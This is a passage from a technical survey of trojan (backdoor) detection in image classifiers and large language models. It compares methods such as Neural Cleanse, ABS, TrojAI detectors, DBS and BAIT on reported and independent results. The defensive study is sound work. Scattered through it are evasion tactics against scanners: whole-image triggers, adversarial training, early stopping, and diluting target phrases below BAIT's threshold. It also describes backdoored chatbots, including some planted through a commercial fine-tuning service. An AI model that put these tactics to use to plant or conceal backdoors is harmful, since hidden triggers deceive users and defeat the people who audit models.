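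Triggers that cover the whole image can also be hard to reconstruct. *REFINE* (2025) tested BTI-DBF on two CIFAR-10 trojans. BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but its reconstruction of a trigger blended into the entire image differed greatly from the original. *REFINE* concludes that a defence should not depend on reconstructing triggers and proposes one that doesn't.

*Checkerboard* (2026), a more recent attack, adds a dense pattern to the whole image and leaves the labels of the poisoned training images correct. Given 5% of the clean data, BTI-DBF failed to find the trigger on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The altered images were spread almost evenly over the classes, so no class looked like a target. *Checkerboard* suggests that the pattern overlaps too much with the ordinary image content for BTI-DBF to separate the two.

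### Ordinary perturbations as evidence

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, use a trained classifier to decide which perturbations look suspicious. They give two reasons why a trojan should affect even perturbations unrelated to the trigger. Training on triggered images moves the boundaries between classes closer to ordinary images, so a smaller change should be enough to cross them. The model also learns to react strongly to a local pattern, so the perturbation may be concentrated in one region.

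Cassandra divides the available clean images into ten batches and calculates two universal perturbations for each. One limits the largest change to any pixel, the other the overall change in terms of the L2 norm. The optimiser aims for a perturbation that changes the label of 80% of images. Cassandra then describes each perturbation in three ways:

- One network analyses the 50 by 50 pixel window with the strongest perturbation, which might contain traces of the trigger.
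- Another network, pre-trained on photographs, analyses the perturbation as a whole.
- A single number, the attack difficulty, is the L1 norm of the perturbation divided by the share of images it fools.

For example, a perturbation with a norm of 900 that fools 90% of images has a difficulty of 1,000, while one with a norm of 400 that fools 80% has a difficulty of 500. A final layer combines all the features into a probability that the model is trojaned, and Cassandra averages this probability over the ten batches.

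The classifier learns from models labeled as clean or trojaned. In cross-validation, where each model is tested by a classifier that has not seen it, Cassandra correctly classified 94.4% of handwritten digit models, 92.5% of TrojAI round 0 models and 92.0% of round 1 models. Neural Cleanse reached 76.6%, 67.5% and 74.0%. Cassandra's accuracy on the digit models was still at least 90% when the test trojans used a different trigger from the training trojans. Without the attack difficulty, its accuracy on round 0 fell from 92.5% to 85.0%.

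On the hidden test set for round 0, Cassandra detected 96% of the trojaned models, and 98.97% of the models it flagged were trojaned. If the set contained equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, the false alarm rate was about 1%. But the hidden models came from the same source as the training models, so the result is weak evidence of how well Cassandra would work on unfamiliar tasks. Shen and colleagues trained ULP, another detector that learns from known models, on 500 models from round 1, but its AUROC on the hidden test set was only 59%. They suspect that it had learned details of the training models that did not generalize.

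Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, detect trojans without a collection of known models. Their data-limited detector needs the model's weights and one clean image per class, and compares two kinds of perturbation for each class $k$. A universal perturbation must change the labels of all images outside $k$ but not those of images in $k$. Each individual perturbation must move one image from another class into $k$. The detector represents both kinds with a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, but does not use their size to decide whether the model has a trojan.

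If $k$ is the target class, both kinds of perturbation should exploit the trojan, because it is the easiest route. The perturbed images should then produce similar activations near the network's output. In an ordinary class, each individual perturbation can exploit a weakness of its own image and needn't resemble the universal one. The detector measures the similarity with the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations:

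$$v_i^{(k)} = \cos\Big(r\big(\hat x_i(u^{(k)})\big),\; r\big(\hat x_i(s^{(k,i)})\big)\Big).$$

Here $r$ gives the activations of the second-to-last layer, $u^{(k)}$ is the universal perturbation, and $s^{(k,i)}$ is the individual perturbation for image $i$. A value near 1 means the activations have nearly the same pattern. A class with high values across the images is a suspected target.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also propose a detector that needs no images. It adjusts random noise until selected neurons respond as strongly as possible. In a trojaned network, the resulting pattern can resemble the trigger. Both detectors had an average AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not show the false alarm rate at a particular one. When Shen and colleagues tried the data-limited version on TrojAI, it classified 85% of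 models correctly in round 1 but only 60% to 65% in the next three rounds.

TRODO, the method in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), starts with images that belong to none of the model's classes, which the model should classify with low confidence. It perturbs them to make the model more confident that they belong to a known class, and measures how much the confidence rises. The reasoning is that a trojan leaves regions where the model confidently classifies inputs unlike its training data, and a small perturbation can push an image into one of them. An unusually large rise is a sign of a trojan, whatever the trigger looks like.

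TRODO classified an average of 90.7% of models correctly in a test on five image datasets, where the triggers made models assign images from every class to one target class. TRODO-Zero, a version for users without training data, reached 79.4%. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS and K-Arm classified about 55% to 65% of the models correctly in the same test. TRODO did less well on the TrojAI image models, where its accuracy ranged from 86.2% in the best round to 61.3% in the worst.

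## Reported detection rates and independent tests

The table below lists the main results of the four 2019 methods. TABOR's results come from the 2020 conference version, which covered more models than the preprint.

| Method | What it judges | Main result | What the result counts | Test cases | Trigger size (share of image) | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A model | 6 of 6 detected, no false alarms | Models with an abnormally small trigger | 6 trojaned and 5 clean models | About 1% or 7% | Training images, or half of the test images |
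| TABOR | A model | 100 of 100 detected, no false alarms | Models in which it flagged the correct target class | 100 trojaned and 5 clean models | Up to about 20% on traffic signs and ImageNet | Clean images |
| ABS | A model | 98–100% | Average share of images that the reconstructed trigger moves into one class | 177 trojaned and 144 clean models | Mostly about 6% | One image per class |
| STRIP | An input | 0–1.85% of triggered inputs missed when it blocks 1% of clean ones | Inputs | 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean images for each of 5 models | From nine pixels to the whole image | A small set of images |

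These results can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Neural Cleanse and TABOR report detection rates for models, while STRIP reports them for inputs. STRIP misses fewer inputs that contain a trigger if the user is willing to block more clean ones. The ABS figure is the average success rate of the triggers it reconstructs.

Reported detection rates depend on the test conditions as well as the measure. Neural Cleanse detected all six trojans in its own paper, but 54 of 100 in TABOR's tests and at most a third in the comparison with ABS when it had one image per class. Both lower results come from papers that introduced competing detectors, whose developers had less reason to look for the settings that best suited Neural Cleanse.

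### What a detection rate means in use

Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, 10 of which are trojaned, using a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

| | Trojaned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 50 | About 59 |
| Passed | 1 | About 940 | About 941 |

Only about 15% of the alarms are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of models that are trojaned, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

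$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15 .$$

If half of the models were trojaned, as in many test sets, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The scan is still useful when trojans are rare, because a model that passes has about a 1 in 940 chance of being trojaned, down from 1 in 100 before the scan. But the company would need another way to examine the 59 flagged models.

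For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the detector on about 330 clean models without a false alarm. Among the original papers, the ABS study used the most clean models, 144.

A second detector could help. If it had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about eight trojaned models and two or three clean ones, so 77% of the models flagged twice would be trojaned. In practice, two detectors that both search for triggers are likely to mistake the same natural features for triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* suggests a more promising combination, in which a quick analysis of the weights selects suspicious models and a trigger search then looks for firmer evidence.

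### How TrojAI tests detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, started TrojAI because many organisations use models they did not train. It funded several research teams to develop detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them in a series of rounds also open to outsiders. The teams were competing with their own methods, but unlike the researchers in the 2019 papers, they couldn't choose the test models.

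For each round, the test team trained clean and trojaned models and divided most of them into three sets. It published the training set for the other teams to use in developing their detectors. It kept the test set on its own servers and ran the submitted detectors there without internet access or help from their developers. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and might gradually have adapted their detectors to the test set. The test team used the third set, the holdout set, to check for this.

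The programme's datasets contained 19,264 models in total, about half of them trojaned. The first image round had 1,000 training models and 100 test models. Later rounds provided fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned, because a user rarely has hundreds of known examples.

The early image rounds used artificial traffic signs. The usual trigger was a coloured polygon, but some triggers were filters that changed the colours of the whole image, and a model could contain up to four triggers. Some triggers worked on every class, while others worked only on one source class, at a certain position or in a certain colour. The test team often put triggers on signs of other classes without changing the labels, a technique that roughly halved Neural Cleanse's detection rate in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

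The test team also tried to make clean and trojaned models easier to tell apart. It required high accuracy, because a badly trained model can consistently confuse two classes, which looks much like a trojan. It trained the models to resist adversarial perturbations as far as was reasonable, to reduce the number of natural triggers. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme.

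### Two ways to score a detector

A TrojAI detector returns a probability $p$ that the model is trojaned. The programme first judged detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average over all test models of

$$-\,y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69.

Cross-entropy depends on both the detector's accuracy and its confidence. A detector that gives every trojaned model a probability of 0.6 and every clean one 0.4 separates them perfectly but still has a cross-entropy of 0.51. One that gives a trojaned model a probability of 0.001 is penalized 6.9 for that model. In the August 2020 round, the Indiana University team had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than constant guessing, even though its detector ranked trojaned models above clean ones more often than chance. The teams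 spent much time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values.

TrojAI therefore switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which depends only on how a detector ranks the clean and trojaned models. The Indiana team's AUROC in the August 2020 round was 0.71.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a particular threshold. If the scores of clean and trojaned models both followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.91 would mean a detection rate of about 60% at a false alarm rate of 5%. In the example of 1,000 models, the company would find six of the ten trojans, and only 11% of its alarms would be correct. Real scores may be distributed differently, so a user would have to measure both error rates at the chosen threshold.

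### Trigger searches compared with weight analysis

The TrojAI teams mainly used trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion, the approach of Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS, searches for a trigger by perturbing inputs. Weight analysis calculates properties of the weights, such as their average and largest values in each layer, and trains a classifier on known examples to recognise trojaned models. It perturbs nothing and usually doesn't need to run the model.

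One version uses the weights themselves, as follows:

1. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, so that what remains is mostly the effect of later training.
2. It ranks the model's arrays of weights by how well each separates known clean models from known trojaned ones, and keeps the best 25.
3. From these arrays, it selects the 1,000 most informative individual weights.
4. It combines them into a probability with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence.

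The table shows the highest AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in the image rounds.

| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
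| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Small differences in this table mean little. With 288 test models, half of them trojaned, an AUROC of 0.92 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.03. The reversal between September 2022 and February 2023 is far larger than that and probably reflects how similar the models were to each other. Weight analysis works well when the test models resemble the known examples. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one image collection, while the February 2023 round used several of each and provided fewer training models. The version of weight analysis described above had an AUROC of 0.96 in the August round and between 0.51 and 0.56 in the February round, depending on its settings.

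Trigger searches depend less on such similarities because they test how the model behaves. They also produce a candidate trigger that a person can inspect, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. But they take much longer, and their AUROC of 0.86 in September 2022 shows that they don't always generalise better.

### How methods derived from ABS performed

The Purdue University group that developed ABS and K-Arm took part in TrojAI from the beginning. It achieved an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four image rounds. Liu and colleagues had extended the ABS code for the competition, so these scores do not measure the version published in 2019.

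The extensions seem to have mattered a great deal. When Shen and colleagues ran ABS on models from the February 2021 round, its AUROC was only 0.55, while the Purdue team reached 0.90 on the hidden test models. The two sets of models were not identical, but Shen and colleagues had excluded filter triggers, which should have made detection easier for ABS.

Natural features account for part of the gap. Reese and colleagues report that EX-RAY, the check that dismisses triggers made of features that normally distinguish two classes, raised the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 percent and that of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent. EX-RAY raised the accuracy of a scanner from another TrojAI team, at SRI International, by only 2 to 15 percent.

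SRI also developed TopoTrigger, which penalises scattered triggers, as TABOR does, but measures scatter by the number of separate pieces. It repeats the search and rewards triggers that differ from those already found, in case the first one is only a natural feature. A classifier trained on models whose status is known then takes the size, shape, colour and success rate of all the candidates as input. Its accuracy rose by about 10 percent with each tenfold increase in the number of training models, so a method that searches for triggers can also depend heavily on known examples.

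The original scanners were too slow to be practical for object detection. An object detector proposes many boxes in each image, and a trigger might affect any of them, so the number of possible searches grows very quickly. Scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, while the limit in the August 2022 round was ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN starts with all the boxes but soon focuses on those whose predictions move most clearly towards the suspected target, and it takes a few hundred seconds per model.

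ODSCAN classified an average of 94% of models correctly in a test on 304 clean and 290 trojaned models from the two object detection rounds. Six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61%, only ten percentage points better than labeling every model clean.

STRIP has no comparable score because the TrojAI detection rounds tested whether methods could identify trojaned models, while STRIP detects trojaned inputs. The best evidence on STRIP therefore remains the tests on images and speech in the SCALE-UP and STEP papers.

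### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The models in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, were trained from random weights, whereas many models in the later TrojAI rounds started from a public, pre-trained model. For each of the challenge's four image collections, the organisers released 250 models for training detectors, half of them trojaned.

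Random starting weights make weight analysis harder because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but moves the weights to different positions. Weights at the same position in two networks may therefore have unrelated functions. A detector can make the weight arrays comparable by sorting the values in each one, but this discards the information about position.

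| Images | Network | AUROC without sorting | AUROC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The labels of the official test models weren't available, so the TrojAI team that produced these results set aside 10% of the training models for testing, or 25 per collection, and averaged over several trials. The AUROCs are therefore imprecise, and they come from detectors trained on many similar models.

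Sorting instead lowered the AUROC on models from the September 2022 TrojAI round, from between 0.96 and 1.00 to between 0.80 and 0.94, depending on the type of network. A user with a single unfamiliar model may not know how its training began and so can't easily tell whether sorting would help. Trigger searches avoid this problem because reordering the neurons does not change how the model responds to an input.

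### Smaller tests of Neural Cleanse and ABS

In *AGNES*, Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023) ran both methods on seven trojaned networks that classify German traffic signs. Their detector, AGNES, is a variant of ABS that groups neurons with similar activations and stimulates only one neuron per group. The trigger was a red patch covering 2.5% of the image, the target class was "stop sign", and 20% of the training images were poisoned. The table shows averages over at least ten runs.

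| Network | Success rate of trigger, ABS | Success rate of trigger, Neural Cleanse | Working triggers, ABS | Working triggers, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 100% | 100% | 7 | 1 |
| Fully connected, 4 hidden layers | 100% | 94% | 6 | 1 |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 100% | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 100% | 31% | 2 | 0 |
| LeNet | 100% | 98% | 12 | 2 |
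| AlexNet | 100% | 7% | 2 | 0 |
| VGG | 84% | 84% | 1 | 1 |

ABS found at least one working trigger in every network, while Neural Cleanse found none in two of them. The last two columns, which Dhonthi and colleagues call "identified backdoors", give the number of reconstructed triggers that worked on at least 80% of the classes. Several of these triggers can belong to the same trojan, so ABS did not find 12 separate trojans in LeNet.

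ABS was less reliable with other triggers. The researchers also tried three fainter versions of the red patch, a faint blue patch and a long, faint red one. Across the 35 combinations of network and trigger, ABS found nothing in seven and AGNES in two.

The tests included no clean models, so they don't measure either method's false alarm rate. That matters most for ABS, which had flagged many clean networks when Liu, Shen and colleagues allowed larger triggers. The high share of poisoned data may also have helped ABS, as it did in the tests by Qiu and colleagues.

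Dhonthi and colleagues point out that the published ABS code differs from the idea behind it. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. The code sets the entire grid to the same high value, which a real input would hardly ever produce. AGNES changes only selected positions, which could explain some of the differences between the two methods, but the study did not test this separately.

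Both methods do worse in comparisons that include clean models. Their accuracy in the TRODO tests was about 55% to 65%, close to the 61% that ODSCAN's developers measured for older scanners on a different task. However, both groups were presenting a new detector of their own.

### Why results fall outside the original papers

A detector can learn the peculiarities of the trojans used to develop it. To measure this, the TrojAI test team ran detectors from each of the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December models but poorly on both other sets, although all three rounds used the same kind of task. Detectors from the team that included Purdue generalised better with each round, and those from February 2021 also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

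The same problem appeared within a single round in February 2021, when several early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the published training models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the training models and much better on the hidden ones, which suggests that the team had removed settings that suited only the training models. The teams did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so they had apparently not adapted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

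Even a method with few settings needs a threshold, and the right value depends on the models. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were robust to changes in network design and source data but extremely sensitive to other details, including the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. When all the models in a paper are trained the same way, most of these details stay constant, so the results may not hold for a model that someone else trained.

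Having few clean models makes this worse, because five clean models from the same training recipe provide little information about other models. The high false alarm rates that Yang and colleagues measured for Neural Cleanse are therefore less surprising.

Most of the original tests also used triggers that matched the detector's assumptions, such as small patches that worked on every class. TrojAI's conditional triggers violated these assumptions, and its filter triggers had no compact shape to reconstruct.

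Adversarial training can reduce false alarms by removing natural triggers, which is why the test team used it. But an attacker can also use it to make a trojan respond only to a precise pattern. If a trigger search reconstructs that pattern only approximately, the result may work only part of the time. ODSCAN's reconstructed triggers often had success rates of 50% to 70% for such trojans, while natural patches in clean models could exceed 50%. The ABS code that Liu and colleagues published saves only triggers with a success rate above 80%, and a defender who used the same cut-off here would miss such trojans.

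The independent tests may themselves overestimate performance, because TrojAI normally included a trojaned model only if its trigger worked reliably. An attacker who can try many times might accept a trigger that works one time in four. The test team later ran the submitted detectors on models whose trojans had been too weak to qualify. In a round on question answering, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05, but in a round on large language models, one of the four best detectors fell to roughly chance level. The language-model comparison used only 12 models with weak trojans.

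### The conclusions of the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, particularly as models became larger. They consider weight analysis fast and effective for small models when known examples are available, but less so for large ones, where a trojan can spread over many weights and change each only slightly. The image results only partly support this, since weight analysis clearly did better in September 2022.

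The test team also combined detectors, which improved the results on the test set, but the gains on the holdout set varied. Combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team, presumably because different methods make different mistakes.

Adapting a method to another kind of model required substantial work, even when the basic idea stayed the same. The programme also found no way to guarantee that a repaired model is free of trojans. Repair usually reduces accuracy a little, so a company that repaired all 59 flagged models in the earlier example would probably make about 50 clean ones slightly less accurate for no benefit. Reese and colleagues recommend combining scans with checks on where the data and model came from, filters on incoming inputs, and monitoring after deployment.

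Attackers who know how a detector works can lower its detection rate, often by training the model to evade it. Theoretical work has also shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some trojans cannot be found by any efficient algorithm.

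## Finding triggers in language models

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by adjusting every pixel in small steps. Text does not allow this, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The attacker's target can also be harder to search for. If a model sorts reviews, the defender can try each class on a short list, but a chatbot can produce any text, so the target could be any sentence. It could also be a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which looks different each time.

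STRIP-ViTA avoids these problems because it never reconstructs a trigger, but a scanner has to search for one.

### Searching for words in text classifiers

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. An optimiser can calculate how a small change to the embedding would affect the loss, but the changed embedding usually doesn't match any token.

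Some methods therefore use the gradient only as a guide for swapping tokens. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe two of them. Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT) starts with filler words and replaces the token at position $i$, whose embedding is $e_i$, with the token whose embedding $e'$ minimises

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i} L .$$

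This estimates how much the swap would change the loss $L$, assuming the loss is roughly linear between the two tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a similar estimate to shortlist swaps for every position, then runs the model on a random selection of them and keeps the best.

DBS (dynamic bound-scaling) instead lets the optimiser mix tokens at first and makes it choose later. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, fill each position $i$ of the trigger with a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. The weight of token $j$ is

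$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)},$$

where the optimiser adjusts the numbers $w_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ is the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with $w$ equal to 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, a mixture that corresponds to no real word. At a temperature of 0.25, they are 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0, so the optimiser has practically chosen the first token.

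A high temperature makes the search easy but produces meaningless mixtures that work even on clean models. A low temperature produces real tokens, but the optimiser soon gets stuck. DBS moves between the two:

1. For each class, the optimiser looks for a trigger that makes the model assign 20 clean texts to that class.
2. At regular intervals, DBS checks the loss. If it is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature.
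3. If the loss is above the bound, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the numbers $w_{ij}$.
4. DBS records a trigger once every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound.
5. It flags the model if the lowest loss for any class is below a threshold.

Step 3 works because the real trigger has a very low loss at every temperature. A high loss therefore shows that the search has gone wrong, a signal that optimisers usually lack. Shen and colleagues found that DBS raised many false alarms without the temperature changes and missed many trojans without the backtracking.

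They tested DBS on about 1,550 models from three TrojAI rounds, roughly half of them trojaned. The table shows the share of models that DBS classified correctly, with UAT for comparison.

| Task | DBS, published training models | DBS, test models | UAT, test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 95.8% | 95.4% | 85.4% |
| Finding names in a text | 91.7% | 91.6% | 89.7% |
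| Answering questions about a text | 97.5% | 90.5% | 78.3% |

These figures combine missed trojans and false alarms, and the paper's main results don't report the two separately. The threshold in step 5 came from a quarter of the published training models, so a user needs similar models already known to be clean or trojaned. But because DBS compares models instead of classes, it works on tasks with only two classes, where Neural Cleanse's outlier test cannot flag anything.

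DBS also detected trojans that have no fixed trigger phrase. On 20 trojaned and 20 clean models for each attack, it classified 95% correctly when the trigger was a sentence structure and 100% when it was a pattern of synonym substitutions. A third attack, SOS, trains the model to ignore incomplete versions of the trigger, so the optimiser gets less guidance from partly correct triggers. DBS classified 87.5% of these models correctly, but only with a threshold of 1 instead of the 0.3 used for the other two attacks. A user who didn't know which attack to expect would not have known which threshold to use.

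An attacker can also stop training before the trigger becomes too reliable. When Shen and colleagues stopped moderately early, the trigger worked about 80% to 85% of the time, and DBS still classified 80% to 85% of models correctly. When they stopped even earlier, DBS did little better than guessing, but the trigger worked only about half the time.

Text classifiers have natural triggers too. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues in the same Purdue University group, deals with more complex triggers and notes that earlier methods work well mainly when the trigger is a single character or word. Natural triggers are also most obvious among single words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the word "magnificent" pushes a review towards "positive" in any competent model, and recommends excluding such words from the search. This is easy for praise and insults but harder for words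 whose association with a class comes from accidents in the training data.

### Why the same search fails on chatbots

Suppose the attacker's target is the sentence "Micheal [sic]! He is the best", which one 7-billion-parameter model splits into seven tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, possible targets of the same length, so a defender can't run a trigger search for each.

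Guangyu Shen, who led the work on K-Arm and DBS, also led the work on *BAIT* (2025), a scanner for generative models. Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to search for the trigger and the target together. They used an optimiser to adjust a trigger until the model gave the same first token in response to many different prompts. They then fixed that token as the start of the target and searched for the second, while trying to keep the model producing the first.

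Searching for triggers rarely worked. Each new token added another requirement, and the loss jumped up and down. On one trojaned model, the loss ended at about 4.5 with each of four search methods, although the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Across the main test models, the average AUROC of five such methods, including DBS at 0.64, was about 0.61.

### BAIT: searching for the target instead

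A chatbot learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the earlier tokens of its own answer. During poisoning, it therefore learns the target partly as a memorised text. If someone writes the first word of the target into the answer, the model may complete the rest even though the prompt contains no trigger. Shen and colleagues turned this into a search over first words:

1. BAIT takes a token from the vocabulary and puts it at the start of the answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
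2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and calculates the entropy of the result.
3. If the entropy is at least 1, the answers differ too much, so BAIT abandons this first token. If it is at most 0.5, BAIT accepts the most probable next token.
4. If the entropy is in between, BAIT tries each of the five most probable tokens and keeps the one whose own successor is most predictable.
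5. It continues for up to 20 tokens, then averages the probabilities of the tokens it has chosen. This average is the Q-score.
6. After trying every token in the vocabulary as the first word, BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

One trojaned model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the trojan. With step 4, BAIT looked one word further. The most probable word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". With 300 prompts instead of 20, the average for "have" would have been about 0.68, so step 4 mainly compensates for having few prompts.

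Shen and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how predictable the target should be. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model produces the whole target, $m$ tokens long, when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the corresponding probability for ordinary answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the training data and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. If the first $t-1$ tokens of the target are already in the answer, the average probability of the next one is approximately at least

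$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}} .$$

The second part of the denominator is close to zero because the vocabulary is large. The bound is therefore about $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, which does not depend on how much data the attacker poisoned. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and ten tokens, the bound for the last token is $0.8^{1.1}$, or 0.78. The derivation assumes that the target appears only in the poisoned data, but the target's first words may well be common ones, such as "We". Measured probabilities sometimes fall below the bound.

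### How well BAIT works

The main test covered 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reported rates for each group imply that BAIT missed one trojaned model and wrongly flagged one clean model. Shen and colleagues trained 55 clean models themselves for this test, and one false alarm in 55 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8% (one-sided 95% limit). BAIT also ranked first in the TrojAI round on large language models.

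BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters, 12 of them trojaned. Scanning one took 53 to 95 minutes on average, depending on the type of model. Scan time depends on vocabulary size as well as model size, because BAIT tries every token as the first word. A 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens took about 40 minutes, while one with 32,000 took about 5.

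BAIT needs a model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, so it can scan some models through an online service. Shen and colleagues planted trojans in three OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, it found "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

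An attacker can weaken the link between the words of the target by inserting some of them into ordinary answers in the training data. With 20% of the data poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the trigger still worked. But the model scored a third lower on ordinary prompts and produced the target in 9% of cases without the trigger.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft later ran BAIT on their own trojaned models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports detection rates of 43%, 92% and 77% on three families of models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. The three rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models. Each total is one more than the number of trojaned models the paper lists, so each may include a clean model. Even so, the rates are lower than the original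 results. BAIT often found texts with a higher Q-score than the real target, and another language model had to judge which of them looked suspicious.

BAIT searches over outputs instead of inputs, but it faces a problem similar to that of natural triggers. A clean model can also complete a stock phrase or a famous quotation with near certainty, whatever the prompt.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

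The challenge's organisers gave competitors a considerable advantage by telling them the target texts. Two language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, each contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets. Competitors also received the triggers for 20 of the targets and had to find those for the other 80 within two days of computing time on one high-end graphics processor.

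The organisers scored the results with two metrics, each ranging from 0 to 1. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings resemble the planted triggers. It takes the best match for each planted trigger, using BLEU, a standard measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. REASR shares its name with the ABS score but measures how closely the model's output resembles the target when the prompt is a submitted string.

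| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any of the targets, but its strings resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. If every wrong guess had scored 0.14, a recall of 0.167 would mean that about 3% of the planted triggers had an exact match. Maloyan and colleagues report that most teams reached a REASR close to 1, even with simple trial-and-error searches.

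Better optimisation would not have solved the problem, because even when competitors started a search from a planted trigger, the optimiser could move away from it to a string that worked better. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, but the planted triggers there still did not consistently work better than nearby strings.

Neural Cleanse and TABOR face a similar false-trigger problem with images, but there mask size offers some way to choose between the candidates. In the challenge, thousands of strings produced the target, and none of the measures that Maloyan and colleagues tried could single out the planted ones. Such strings may also exploit weaknesses unrelated to the trojan, much as the toaster sticker works on an untampered classifier. Finding a string that produces a harmful sentence is therefore weak evidence that someone trained the model to respond to it.

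The challenge contained only trojaned models, so it didn't measure false alarms. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), which looks back at the results, suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but this hasn't been tested.

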